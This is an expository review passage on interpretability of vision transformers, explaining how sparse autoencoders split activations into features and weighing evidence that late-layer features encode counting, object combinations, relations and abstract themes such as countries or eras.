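# Counting, object combinations and other high-level concepts in vision transformer features

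## Vision transformers, sparse autoencoders and what counts as a compositional concept

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Internally, the network represents the image as long lists of numbers, called activations, and no single number has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple two-layer network that researchers train on these activations to split them into separate parts called features. Many features match things that people have words for, such as an edge, a colour or a dog's ear. Some features in the late layers appear to match more elaborate things, such as several identical animals, a mother with her young, one animal eating another, or a whole country.

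It is hard to tell whether a feature encodes what it appears to encode. A photograph of three dogs usually contains more fur, more legs and less empty lawn than a photograph of one dog, so a feature that seems to encode number could be responding to any of these instead. Before weighing the evidence, one needs to know what a feature is, where in the network it sits, and what it would have to do to justify a label like "three" or "eating".

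### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which splits an image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches $P$ pixels wide, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A colour photograph of three dogs on a lawn, 224 pixels on each side, therefore gives 196 patches when each is 16 pixels wide. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. In the smallest model in the paper, this vector also happens to have 768 entries. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch lay in the image, to produce a patch token. It also places a [CLS] token (short for "classification") at the front of the sequence. This token starts out identical for every image and belongs to no region.

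These 197 vectors pass through 12 layers, each of which makes two additions to them:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN rescales the vectors. MSA, multi-head self-attention, is the only step where tokens exchange information. Each token receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens, with larger weights for tokens that match it in a learned sense. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then transforms every token separately. Each step adds to the old vector, so every token has a running total, called the residual stream, that persists from the first layer to the last. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) borrows the phrase "communication channel" for this stream, since each module takes its input from it and adds its output back. After the last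 layer, the [CLS] token's vector serves as the summary of the image.

No patch in the example contains a whole dog, so if the network represents the fact that there are three dogs, attention must have combined information from distant patches.

Five models recur in the research, and they differ mainly in their training objectives. The supervised ViT learned to predict human-assigned categories from the [CLS] token. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with their texts to identify which images and texts in a batch belonged together. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) instead trained its model to classify each possible image–text pair separately as matching or not, and added captioning and two image-only tasks. The model has no [CLS] token, so an attention layer at the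 end pools the patch tokens into one vector. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used no text. It trained a student network on 142 million images to match the output of a teacher, a slowly updated average of the student, when the two received different crops of the same image. The student also learned to match the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this method to 6.7 billion parameters and a training set built around 1.7 billion images, and added a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

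The training signal plausibly affects which high-level concepts can be found in a model's features. Captions contain words such as "three", "eating" and "Brazil", so training directly rewarded CLIP and SigLIP 2 for representing these concepts. Oquab and colleagues object that captions only approximate what an image contains. But the DINO objective may be poorly suited to number, because it pushes the outputs for different crops of an image together, even when one crop shows three dogs and another shows only one.

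### Why single neurons mix concepts

The most obvious way to interpret the network is to check which images activate each of its neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal classifier in which each neuron would fire only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real neurons often respond to more than one, and such neurons are called polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions a neuron in an older vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives cellphones and rulers as another example.

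The usual explanation is superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can assign each concept one of these. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, activity along one slightly affects the values read along others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that superposition works when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one image, so most of the possible interference never occurs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explicitly distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. A network with two neurons and only two concepts has no superposition, but both neurons will be polysemantic if the concepts lie along the diagonals.

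There is reason to expect the problem to be worst for the concepts discussed here. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional image network, rises with depth. It suggests that this is because later layers represent rarer concepts, such as floppy ears rather than edges, and rare concepts can be superposed with less interference. Images of one animal eating another are rarer still than images of floppy ears. This is an expectation rather than a measurement on ViTs, and the paper warns that the detailed geometry of its toy models may not carry over to real networks.

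### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. It takes one activation vector $x$, with $d$ entries, and describes it with $n$ features, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

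The first equation is the encoder. It computes one score per feature, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. What remains in $f(x)$ are the features' activations. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector by adding up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each multiplied by the activation of its feature. A column of this matrix is the decoder direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

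$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores and discards the rest instead of using an L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps $k$ scores per input on average across a batch, so a crowded image can use more features than an empty one. In a Matryoshka SAE, the dictionary is nested, and the first few hundred entries must give a fair reconstruction on their own.

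A small worked example shows what the penalty is for. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, spaced evenly around a circle: "dog" at (1, 0), "leash" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "boat" at (−0.5, −0.87). The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions. An image with only a dog gives the activation (1, 0). The three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero, and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly, even though three concepts share two dimensions.

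The three directions sum to zero, however, so adding 0.5 to every activation doesn't change the reconstruction. The activations (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) rebuild the same point, so the reconstruction error alone doesn't favor the description "dog" over "much dog, some leash, some boat". The L1 penalty favors "dog" because its activations sum to 1 rather than 2.5. But the penalty also makes every active feature slightly too weak, which TopK avoids. With $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, the loss for the dog image is lowest when the dog activation is 0.9 rather than 1.

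When the dog is on a leash, the activation is the sum of the dog and leash directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5 for dog, 0.5 for leash and −1 for boat. The right two features fire at half strength, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half the original activation. Superposition is therefore hardest for things that occur together, which are what make up compositional concepts. A fourth dictionary entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would fix the reconstruction with one active feature instead of two, so the pressure for sparsity can favour combined features.

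Real dictionaries are far larger. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, expand 768 dimensions to 49,152 features, and Stevens and colleagues use 24,576. Vision SAEs can also be much less sparse than language SAEs. Joseph and colleagues count more than 500 active features per patch in a CLIP model, against 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the small language model GPT-2. When they forced the number per patch down to 64 or 128, some features still mixed unrelated things.

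SAEs never reconstruct a network's activations perfectly either. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepts SAEs that leave up to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, and no feature captures the unexplained part. Failing to find a "three" feature therefore does not show that the network has no representation of three.

### Four kinds of high-level concept

Writers tend to call all striking late-layer features "abstract" or "high-level", but it helps to separate four kinds: quantity, combination, relation and abstract theme. A feature must meet different criteria to count as each kind, and different features can be mistaken for each. The first three kinds are compositional, meaning they depend on how several things occur together, but an abstract theme need not be.

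Quantity concepts include "one", "several" and "exactly three", and each requires a different response. A feature for "several" has to switch on somewhere above one and stay on as the number grows. A feature for "exactly three" has to fire for three dogs but not for two or four, so its activation can't simply rise with number. If the concept is number and not "number of dogs", the response should also hold when the dogs are replaced with cups. The simplest way for a feature to appear to count is to measure area. Three dogs usually cover more patches than one, so a feature that measures the amount of dog in the picture will rank images in nearly the same order as a feature that counts.

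The test for a feature that seems to represent a combination, such as a dog and a leash, is how it responds when one of them is missing. Suppose a feature receives 1 from a dog and 1 from a leash. Its activation is 2 when both are present and 1 when only one is, so its top-ranked images all show both, even though the feature only adds its inputs. If 1.5 is subtracted before the ReLU, the pair gives 0.5 and each part alone gives 0, which makes it a genuine conjunction feature. Only images with a single part distinguish the two features, and those images are further down the ranking, where researchers look less often. A scenery feature can also be mistaken for a conjunction feature. Dogs on leashes are mostly on pavements and in parks, so a feature for such places would fire on the same photographs.

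A feature for a relation must capture more than the presence of both objects. A feature for "A eating B" should respond less when the two animals merely stand side by side, and it should distinguish a snake eating a frog from a frog eating a snake. A list of the objects present cannot do this, because it doesn't record which object has which role. In most photographs, however, a feature that detects an open mouth close to another object could be mistaken for one that detects eating. "A the same as B" is an especially abstract relation, since a feature for it should fire for two identical cups and for two identical dogs but not for a dog beside a cup. The obvious alternative explanation for such a feature is that it detects repeated texture, because identical objects have the same colours and edges.

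A feature for an abstract theme, such as an era or a country, has to fire on images that look different from one another and stay off for lookalikes that do not belong. Stevens and colleagues describe a CLIP feature that responds to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The nearest feature they found in DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it fired most strongly on lamps. This fits the idea that models learn such themes from captions, though comparing features by hand, one concept at a time, cannot rule out such a feature elsewhere in DINOv2. A feature that seems to represent "the 1920s" may only be responding to sepia and film grain.

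A common measure of feature quality is biased against all four kinds. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores a feature by how similar its activating images are to one another, as measured with DINOv2. The best raw CLIP neurons score 0.01, while the best features of a BatchTopK SAE no wider than the layer score 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the layer. This is good evidence that SAEs separate things that neurons mix. But the highest scores go to features for things like close-up koalas. A true "exactly three" feature would fire for three dogs, three cups and three boats. Because those images are dissimilar, it would score about as badly as a feature that mixes unrelated objects.

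### Standing for a combination and being built from parts

"Compositional" can also describe how the network computes a feature. A dog feature in a late layer very probably depends on features for snouts, ears and fur in earlier layers, but it stands for one thing, a dog. Nearly every late feature would be compositional in this sense. The four kinds above concern what a feature's activation tracks, however the network computes it.

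A network can also represent a combination without having a feature for it. If the dog feature and the leash feature are both active, later layers can use the information that both are present. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition from superposition, two ideas that the phrase "distributed representation" conflates. In composition, independent components such as "dog" and "leash" combine to describe an input, while in superposition the components share dimensions. An SAE is meant to undo superposition, ideally while leaving composition alone, so that "dog" and "leash" remain separate entries.

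An SAE can compute "dog and leash" even if the two are represented separately in the ViT's activation. Its encoder has the same form as the worked example of a conjunction, a weighted sum with a bias and a ReLU. A conjunction feature therefore shows how the SAE describes the activation, but leaves open whether the ViT itself uses the conjunction.

Researchers study how a feature forms by tracing circuits, which are chains of features across layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the model's output through features in the next layer, keeps the strongest links, and tests them by setting upstream features to their median value. In the supervised ViT, downstream features in the traced circuits lost activation by a score of 54.5 per cent, against 35.6 per cent for circuits of randomly chosen features. The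 difference indicates that the links are real, though the high score for random circuits suggests that features in adjacent layers depend on one another rather broadly. The method also averages each feature over all tokens to keep the circuits readable. This matters little for "dog", but it discards the information about what is where that a relation depends on.

### Why researchers look in late layers and at the [CLS] token

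Early features tend to be local. One first-layer feature in the same work detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies inside a single patch. By the sixth layer, a feature activates on the foreheads of many different animals. The paper's annotations of 6,600 features across three models show a general drift from colours and lines towards objects and other semantic content. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found that the average distance across which attention gathers information grows with depth, which would help to explain this drift.

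The [CLS] token is used partly for convenience, since it gives one vector per image. A concept such as "three dogs" is also a property of the whole image rather than of any patch. The supervised ViT and DINOv2 apply a training loss directly to this token, so the information needed for the whole-image task has to end up there. In their CLIP dictionaries, Joseph and colleagues found that the share of features that ever fire rises with depth for the [CLS] token and falls for patch tokens. They interpret this as information moving from the patches into the [CLS] token. The evidence is indirect, because the share of live features also depends on how well each SAE was trained.

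None of this rules out compositional features elsewhere. Some attention heads reach across most of the image even in the first layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that most earlier studies looked only at the late layers, so the lack of reports from the middle layers is weak evidence that they lack such features. Among the middle-layer features that the paper's annotators found hard to interpret, some were for the gap between two objects, which is at least partly a relation, and others were for vanishing points.

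Late patch tokens are not purely local either. Siméoni and colleagues observed that as training went on, patch outputs grew more similar to the [CLS] token and lost some of their local character, which their added loss term was meant, in part, to correct. When an SAE feature activates on a late patch, the highlighted region may therefore be where the network stored information about the whole image, and what the feature responds to may be elsewhere in the picture.

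## What the most strongly activating images suggest

The features of an SAE come without labels, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one and decide what those images have in common. Most reports of high-level features began this way.

### The usual search

Researchers run a collection of images, usually ImageNet, through the vision transformer, record the activations at one layer and pass them through the SAE's encoder. For each feature, they keep the images with the highest activations, perhaps 16, along with some statistics. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, record how often each feature fires and its mean activation when it does. Researchers discard dead features, which never fire, and set aside most features that fire rarely and weakly, because their top images tend to have nothing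 visible in common. They can then sort the rest by label entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and look at the top images.

To compute the entropy, one adds up the feature's activation on the images of each class $c$ and divides by the total, which gives a share $p_c$. The entropy in bits is then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on its top 16 images. If all 16 belong to one class, that class has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If they come from 16 different classes, each share is 1/16 and the entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits. A feature for one animal eating another should be near the upper end of this range, since ImageNet might label one of its images as a snake and the next as an owl. Features with high entropy are therefore a sensible place to look for concepts that span multiple ImageNet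 classes.

A feature that fires at random also has high entropy. Sixteen images drawn at random from 1,000 equally large classes have about an 89 per cent chance of all coming from different classes, which again gives an entropy of 4 bits. This is why the filters for frequency and mean activation come first. But those filters can also remove genuine features for rare events, because such features fire rarely. If only one image in 10,000 shows an animal eating another, a set of 50,000 images contains five examples, so at least 11 of the top 16 images must show something else.

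High entropy doesn't distinguish elaborate concepts from plain ones either. ImageNet has 118 classes of dogs, so an ordinary dog feature can reach 4 bits. Lim and colleagues therefore also look at the standard deviation of the class numbers, which follow a hierarchy of meanings. Dog classes have neighbouring numbers, so a dog feature has high entropy but a low standard deviation (about 34 if it fires on all breeds equally, against about 289 for classes drawn at random). A feature for the colour blue has high values for both. Neither statistic can separate a "three dogs" feature from a "dog" feature, so telling them apart requires looking at the images.

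### Fry's features in CLIP

Hugo Fry carried out an early search of this kind in 2024 by training an SAE on the [CLS] token in a late layer of CLIP ViT-Large, using ImageNet-1k. The SAE had 65,536 features, 64 for each of the token's 1,024 dimensions. About 26 features fired on an average image, and the SAE explained 86 per cent of the variance in the activations. Lim and colleagues later retrained an SAE with Fry's settings and got 29 active features per image and almost the same reconstruction error. The training procedure is evidently repeatable, though similar averages don't show that the two SAEs learned the same features.

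Fry displayed the top 16 images for a selection of features and gave each a short label. Here are the labels that bear on high-level concepts, sorted by kind, with a simpler property that might produce a similar set of images:

| Fry's label | Kind | Simpler property |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical animals or people | Quantity, together with the relation "same as" | Repeated texture, or a large area covered by animals |
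| Mothers and babies | Combination, possibly a relation | A large and a small animal close together |
| Animals eating other animals | Relation | An open mouth next to something |
| World War I; the 1950s | Abstract theme | The look of old photographs |
| France; Turkey; Italy | Abstract theme | Writing in the local language |
| Harry Potter; Doctor Who; Disney | Abstract theme | Costumes or a drawing style |

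The images are most persuasive for the features that respond to themes. The France feature fires on the French football team's kit and on a Rafale fighter jet, which share no obvious colour or texture. The Doctor Who feature fires on a penguin wearing the scarf of Tom Baker's Doctor. The Italy feature's strongest images include a photograph of a dog whose only visible link to Italy is a watermark with a web address ending in ".it". This suggests a rather abstract concept of Italy, but it also shows that text contributes to the feature's activation. Measuring how much would require Italian scenes without text.

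The same kind of grid is much weaker evidence for the first three rows of the table. If eating happens to produce the clearest open mouths, the top 16 images won't include the photographs that would distinguish a feature for eating from one for open mouths, such as a photograph of a yawning lion beside its cub.

A feature might respond to some accidental property of its top images, so Fry checked four features with feature visualization. In this technique, an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the feature activates strongly, rather than selecting images from the dataset. The artificial image for a tennis feature contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", the initials of the Association of Tennis Professionals. The other three features were for Border Terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches or in foliage.

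These checks make it less likely that the labels are accidents of ImageNet, because the artificial images contain no ImageNet photographs. They can't exclude accidents of CLIP's own training data, which is presumably where the letters came from. The four features don't include repetition, mothers with young or eating, and only "birds on branches" is compositional. An artificial image with a bird and a branch shows that the two together activate the feature, but not whether a bird on a lawn would too. Fry found the technique too dependent on its settings, and too computationally demanding, to apply to a whole dictionary. An attempt to name features by passing ImageNet's class names through CLIP's text encoder failed.

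The vast majority of the dictionary's features were uninterpretable and formed a cluster that fired very rarely, with low mean activations and high label entropy. Their encoder directions were so similar that Fry regarded the whole cluster as a single feature, copied thousands of times. A dictionary a quarter of the size had the same problem. There, one image activated 6,458 features, 39 per cent of the total, while the average image activated about 26. Sorting this dictionary by label entropy alone would have turned up mostly uninterpretable features.

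Fry blamed the cluster partly on ImageNet, whose images are too uniform to need so many features; more than one in ten shows a dog. The dataset also shaped the readable features. The images for the Italy feature include a surprising number of ambulances, and those for the Harry Potter feature include many bridges, because ImageNet has classes for ambulances and bridges but not for Italian streets or film sets. The feature that Fry labelled "rain" fires on rain gauges. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports the same dependence in another model, Gemma 3's image encoder, where the features of an SAE trained on ImageNet cluster around animals, foliage and human poses.

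When Fry replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, CLIP unexpectedly became slightly better at matching ImageNet pictures with their class names. This is probably because the SAE dropped information that helps CLIP with the wider internet but hurts its accuracy on ImageNet. If so, the dictionary describes only part of CLIP, and Fry's list could be missing some compositional features because they weren't useful for reconstructing CLIP's activations on ImageNet.

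A feature's top images can also show a combination that the feature doesn't represent, simply because that combination is common in ImageNet. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) used SAE features to audit the dataset and found that about 75 per cent of its leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15 per cent are underwater. If a feature responded to leatherbacks and ignored the background, about 12 of its top 16 images would show beaches, and a reader could mislabel it "turtle on a beach".

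### Where a feature fires and what sets it off

A feature of the [CLS] token has no location in the image. Lim and colleagues trained their SAE, PatchSAE, on the [CLS] token and all the patch tokens of the second-last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, so that they could map where each feature is active. They multiply each image patch by the feature's activation there, which darkens the patches where the feature is weak or absent. In two photographs of hens in different settings, one feature highlighted the bird in both, while others highlighted yellow areas in one and a net in the other.

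Such a map can correct a label. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, give the example of a feature labelled "dog", which might depend on the whole animal or just on the texture of fur. But patch-level features complicate the study of number. Lim and colleagues rank images by counting the patches on which the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. This ranks images by the area the feature covers, so an ordinary dog feature will have both close-ups and groups of dogs among its top images, and someone who sees mostly groups may label it "several dogs". Choi and Lim instead average the activation over all patches, which also favours larger areas.

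A second difficulty is that the patches where a feature fires may not contain what triggers it. The best evidence comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), in which Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of DINOv2, with 32,000 features and only about eight active per token. They required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations to make the dictionary more stable between training runs.

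Fel and colleagues didn't begin by browsing top images. They asked which features matter for recognising each ImageNet class. A linear classifier predicts the classes from the activations $A$ by multiplying them with its weights, $Y = AW^\top$. Since the SAE approximates $A$ by $ZD$, where $Z$ holds the feature activations and $D$ the decoder directions, the prediction is approximately

$$Y \approx Z\,(DW^\top)$$

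The matrix in brackets gives the effect of each feature on each class. Multiplying a feature's effect on a class by its average activation gives its importance for that class. Across a wide range of classes, the most important features included some for the object or its parts, as expected, but also one that fired nearly everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call such features "Elsewhere" concepts.

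In a rabbit photograph, such a feature activates on the grass around the animal, but only when the animal is visible. From the map alone, one would naturally label it "grass" or "background". Fel and colleagues found this dependence with RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and measures how the feature's activation changes. They masked the image 8,000 times and scored each location by the feature's average activation when that location was visible. The animal had the highest scores, and when it was hidden, the feature stopped firing on the background. They interpret this as a learned negation, meaning that there is a rabbit in the image but not at this patch.

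Of the four kinds, this feature is a combination. It activates only when the image contains a rabbit and the patch does not show it. The evidence is unusually strong because it covers what happens when either condition fails. It is less certain that the network computes anything like a "not", because a feature for "background of a rabbit photograph" would activate in exactly the same places. DINOv2's classifier uses the average of all the patch tokens along with the [CLS] token, so it helps if background patches also carry the information that this is a rabbit photograph.

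The importance score also favours features that fire over a large area of the image. In an image of 256 patches, a feature that fires with strength 1 on the 30 patches of a rabbit has an average activation of 0.12. A feature that fires equally strongly on the other 226 patches has an average of 0.88, so it gets about seven times the importance for the same effect on the classifier. This doesn't make such features less real, but their high ranking reflects their area as much as how informative they are.

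*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns more generally that top images explain a feature well only when the feature is local. Ro and colleagues propose a way to identify local features. They take a feature's five top images and cut two overlapping crops from each, shifted by one patch. The shared patches have identical pixels in both crops, and only their position and the strip at the edge differ. They then measure how far the feature's activation has to move across the shared patches to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. For a grid of 13 × 13 shared patches, a feature whose activation doesn't move scores 0, and one whose activation moves nine patches sideways scores 9/18.4, or 0.49.

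Most CLIP features in the dictionaries scored low, but some formed separate peaks at the high end. High-scoring features appear to hold information about the whole image, and where they fire is close to arbitrary. A low score is harder to interpret. An "Elsewhere" feature's activation depends on an animal in another part of the picture, but the feature would probably score low because its map would cover the same background in both crops.

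Patch-level SAEs may also split up concepts. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that ordinary SAE training treats patches as independent, although neighbouring patches usually belong to the same thing. Their alternative, which takes neighbours into account, recovered the true concepts better in 96 per cent of comparisons on synthetic data. A predator and its prey extend over many patches, so an ordinary patch-level SAE might well represent the scene with several features where an SAE on the [CLS] token would use one.

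### Number, combination and relation in later work

Later studies contain more examples of the four kinds, but number is the rarest. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes one feature that fires on phrases such as "Four photos" and another that fires on plurals such as "Several different kites". Both come from the text-processing part of a diffusion transformer, a network that generates images from text. They respond to number words, which is much easier than counting things in a picture. None of the image features mentioned here has an exact number in its label, and Fry's feature for repetition is the closest to quantity. Testing that feature properly would take images that vary number separately from area, such as the synthetic ones in *NumerosityVLM* (2026).

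Combinations are more common, and most of them join properties of a single object. Lim and colleagues' examples include features for yellow flowers and for dogs with black, white and brown coats. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) looks for such features with a measure called concept coverage, the share of a feature's top images in which a given property appears. The top images for one feature all seem to show a white throat and black eyes. But high coverage for two properties doesn't establish a conjunction, since a feature that simply adds its responses to each property could score just as well. And if nearly every animal in the dataset has black eyes, high coverage for black eyes isn't evidence that the feature responds to them. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports a "mixture of fruit" feature, which comes closer to a combination of separate objects, but it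 could be a feature for fruit that responds most strongly to images with a lot of it.

The reported relations mostly involve hands. One feature in *DifFRACT*, from the part of the network that processes the image, fires on hands gripping a phone, a remote control or a bottle. The active region follows the position of the fingers, so the feature may encode the shape of a closed hand, whether or not it holds anything. Testing the feature on a photograph of an empty, half-closed hand would help to decide. Another feature fires on reflections in water and glass, whatever the reflected object is. It may encode the relation "same as", since a reflection matches the thing it reflects, or it may respond to the look of shiny surfaces.

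*VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes late CLIP layers in general as encoding "scene-level events", and Choi and Lim include actions among the concepts their features capture. A feature could fit either description without encoding a true relation, which would record who does what to whom. For example, a feature for a kitchen full of utensils could be mistaken for a feature for "cooking".

Abstract themes are again the best supported, because some hold up outside the dataset in which researchers found them. PatchSAE has a Christmas feature that fires on Christmas objects and also on the written word. A feature for hockey and skating, found on ImageNet, also picked out a hockey game in the background of one picture in a food dataset and a game character on roller skates in another. On collections of flowers and pets, which had no hockey or skating to detect, its activation was low and its top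 images made no sense. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features in DINOv2 that fire only on its registers, four extra tokens that, like [CLS], belong to no patch. These features respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as motion blur, lighting and artistic style. Like themes, they apply across different subjects, but they describe how a picture looks rather than what it is about.

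### Chosen examples and random ones

Researchers pick striking features from dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries, so some striking grids could be due to luck. For a property found in half of all images, such as being outdoors, a feature with no preference has a chance of 1 in $2^{16}$, or 1 in 65,536, of showing it in all 16 top images. A dictionary of Fry's size would contain about one such feature by chance. For a property found in one image in ten, the chance is 1 in $10^{16}$, which is too small for luck to be a plausible explanation. The features for eating and for mothers with young surely respond to something that their top images share, but we don't know which shared property it is.

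Grids of top images aren't always coherent. When Fry made the same grids for CLIP's neurons, each seemed to mix three or four unrelated things. But *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) shows that coherent grids can appear even when SAEs are trained only on a ViT's activations on random noise. Among 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the top images for some of these features had a clear common subject, such as furry dogs, cheeseburgers, watermarks or, in one later layer, fingers holding organic objects. One interpretation is that noise activates concepts the ViT already has, and the SAE picks these up. If so, the features are genuine, but a readable grid, even one that suggests a relation, is not evidence that the SAE learned the concept from examples of it.

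Nearly all the labels for number, combination and relation in this section rest on features that someone chose to show. "Elsewhere" concepts are a partial exception, since Fel and colleagues ranked features by a fixed score and repeatedly found the same pattern across classes, although they show maps for only a few animals, such as rabbits, foxes and cats. Other results, including the activation statistics of Lim and colleagues and the crop test of Ro and colleagues, cover whole dictionaries but come without labels, so we can't tell from them how many features are compositional.

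One test in Fry's study, an online game, doesn't depend on choosing good features. Players see only the features that are active for a hidden image and guess what the image shows. This works only if the strongest features for an arbitrary image are interpretable. Apparently they often are, but Fry offered the game as a demonstration and gave no success rate. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* also starts from images and shows the three strongest features for each, and it acknowledges that some of these have no clear meaning. Even a high success rate in the game would mainly be evidence for the simpler labels, since a player can recognise a photograph of a lion with its prey from "lion", "grass" and "meat" without a feature for eating.

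## Human ratings of features across layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* avoids the problem of hand-picked examples by using random samples. Its raters judged features from the early, middle and late layers, so the study also gives some evidence about which layers contain readable features.

### Blind ratings of features and neurons

The study covers base-size versions of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, with a separate TopK SAE for the residual stream at each layer. Each SAE was trained on all of its layer's tokens, so [CLS] vectors made up only about 0.5 per cent of the training data for the supervised ViT. The SAE features mostly describe patches and may miss whole-image properties that Fry's SAE, trained only on the [CLS] token, could pick up.

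A grid of top images reveals little about an early feature, which may fire on a single patch in each image, so the researchers also displayed the patches with the highest activations and the ImageNet class of each image. For late layers, they added a "logit lens" reading, which shows the classes that a feature's direction would favour if applied directly to the model's output. This extra information helps raters identify features that respond to objects, but it may also lead them to name one class when the feature responds to something that many classes share.

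The researchers drew 640 visualizations per layer at random from SAE features and raw neurons. Without knowing which type they were viewing, they rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), with a brief explanation. Then 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no background in the field followed the same procedure for about two hours each, because people who work on SAEs might be generous to anything that looks like a feature.

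Both groups rated features well above neurons at every layer. Since the raters were blind and the samples random, wishful thinking and selective sampling are unlikely to explain the gap. But a rating records only whether someone saw a common pattern, not whether that pattern drives the feature. A rater who mistook an open-mouth feature for an eating feature would still give it a 1. The averages also hide some detail, since a layer scores 0.5 whether every rating is "maybe" or half are "yes" and half are "no".

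### Why the middle layers score lower

Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. The researchers attribute the dip to the hard-to-read features mentioned earlier, such as those for vanishing points and the gap between two objects. If they are right, features that involve relations get the lowest ratings. A rater with little time for each picture will spot "dog" but may well miss "the gap between two things". The students probably were short of time, since they had about 15 seconds per sample if between them they rated every sample from one model once.

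The dip could also come from the SAEs. Deeper layers, except for the last two, generally needed more features or more active ones to keep the unexplained variance below the 15 per cent limit. In the middle layers, the features often fell into two groups, one that fired often and strongly and one that fired selectively. Features that fire on a large share of patches tend to have top images with little in common, so a large frequent group could lower the average rating even if no abstract concepts were involved. Comparing the ratings of the two groups within a layer would help to separate these explanations.

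An automated comparison also favours a late layer. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post, presents TopK SAEs for eight of the 24 layers in a large CLIP model. Each SAE has 65,536 features, of which 32 are active per token, and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images. In Sort Eval, an automated interpretability test that Anthropic developed, layer 20 was the most monosemantic, meaning that its features most often stood for one thing. The post suggests layer 20 as a reasonable alternative to layer 22, which earlier work had mostly used.

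This agrees with the human ratings about late layers, though the post warns that it hasn't shown anything rigorously. The features at layer 20 also fired most often across the dataset. A feature that fires often has more good examples, so its top images can look cleaner even if it is no more specific than a rare feature in another layer. A fair comparison would use features that fire about equally often.

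The post also found that patches near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than those near the centre, presumably because the main objects are usually in the middle. If so, the SAEs lose the most information where two animals are most likely to be interacting.

### Eleven categories and none for number

For the second part of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers wrote an interpretation for 200 features in each layer of each model, 6,600 in total. They then sorted the features into categories and repeatedly checked one another's work. The total implies 11 layers per model, although models of this size have 12. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 10, so its "final layer" is apparently the second to last.

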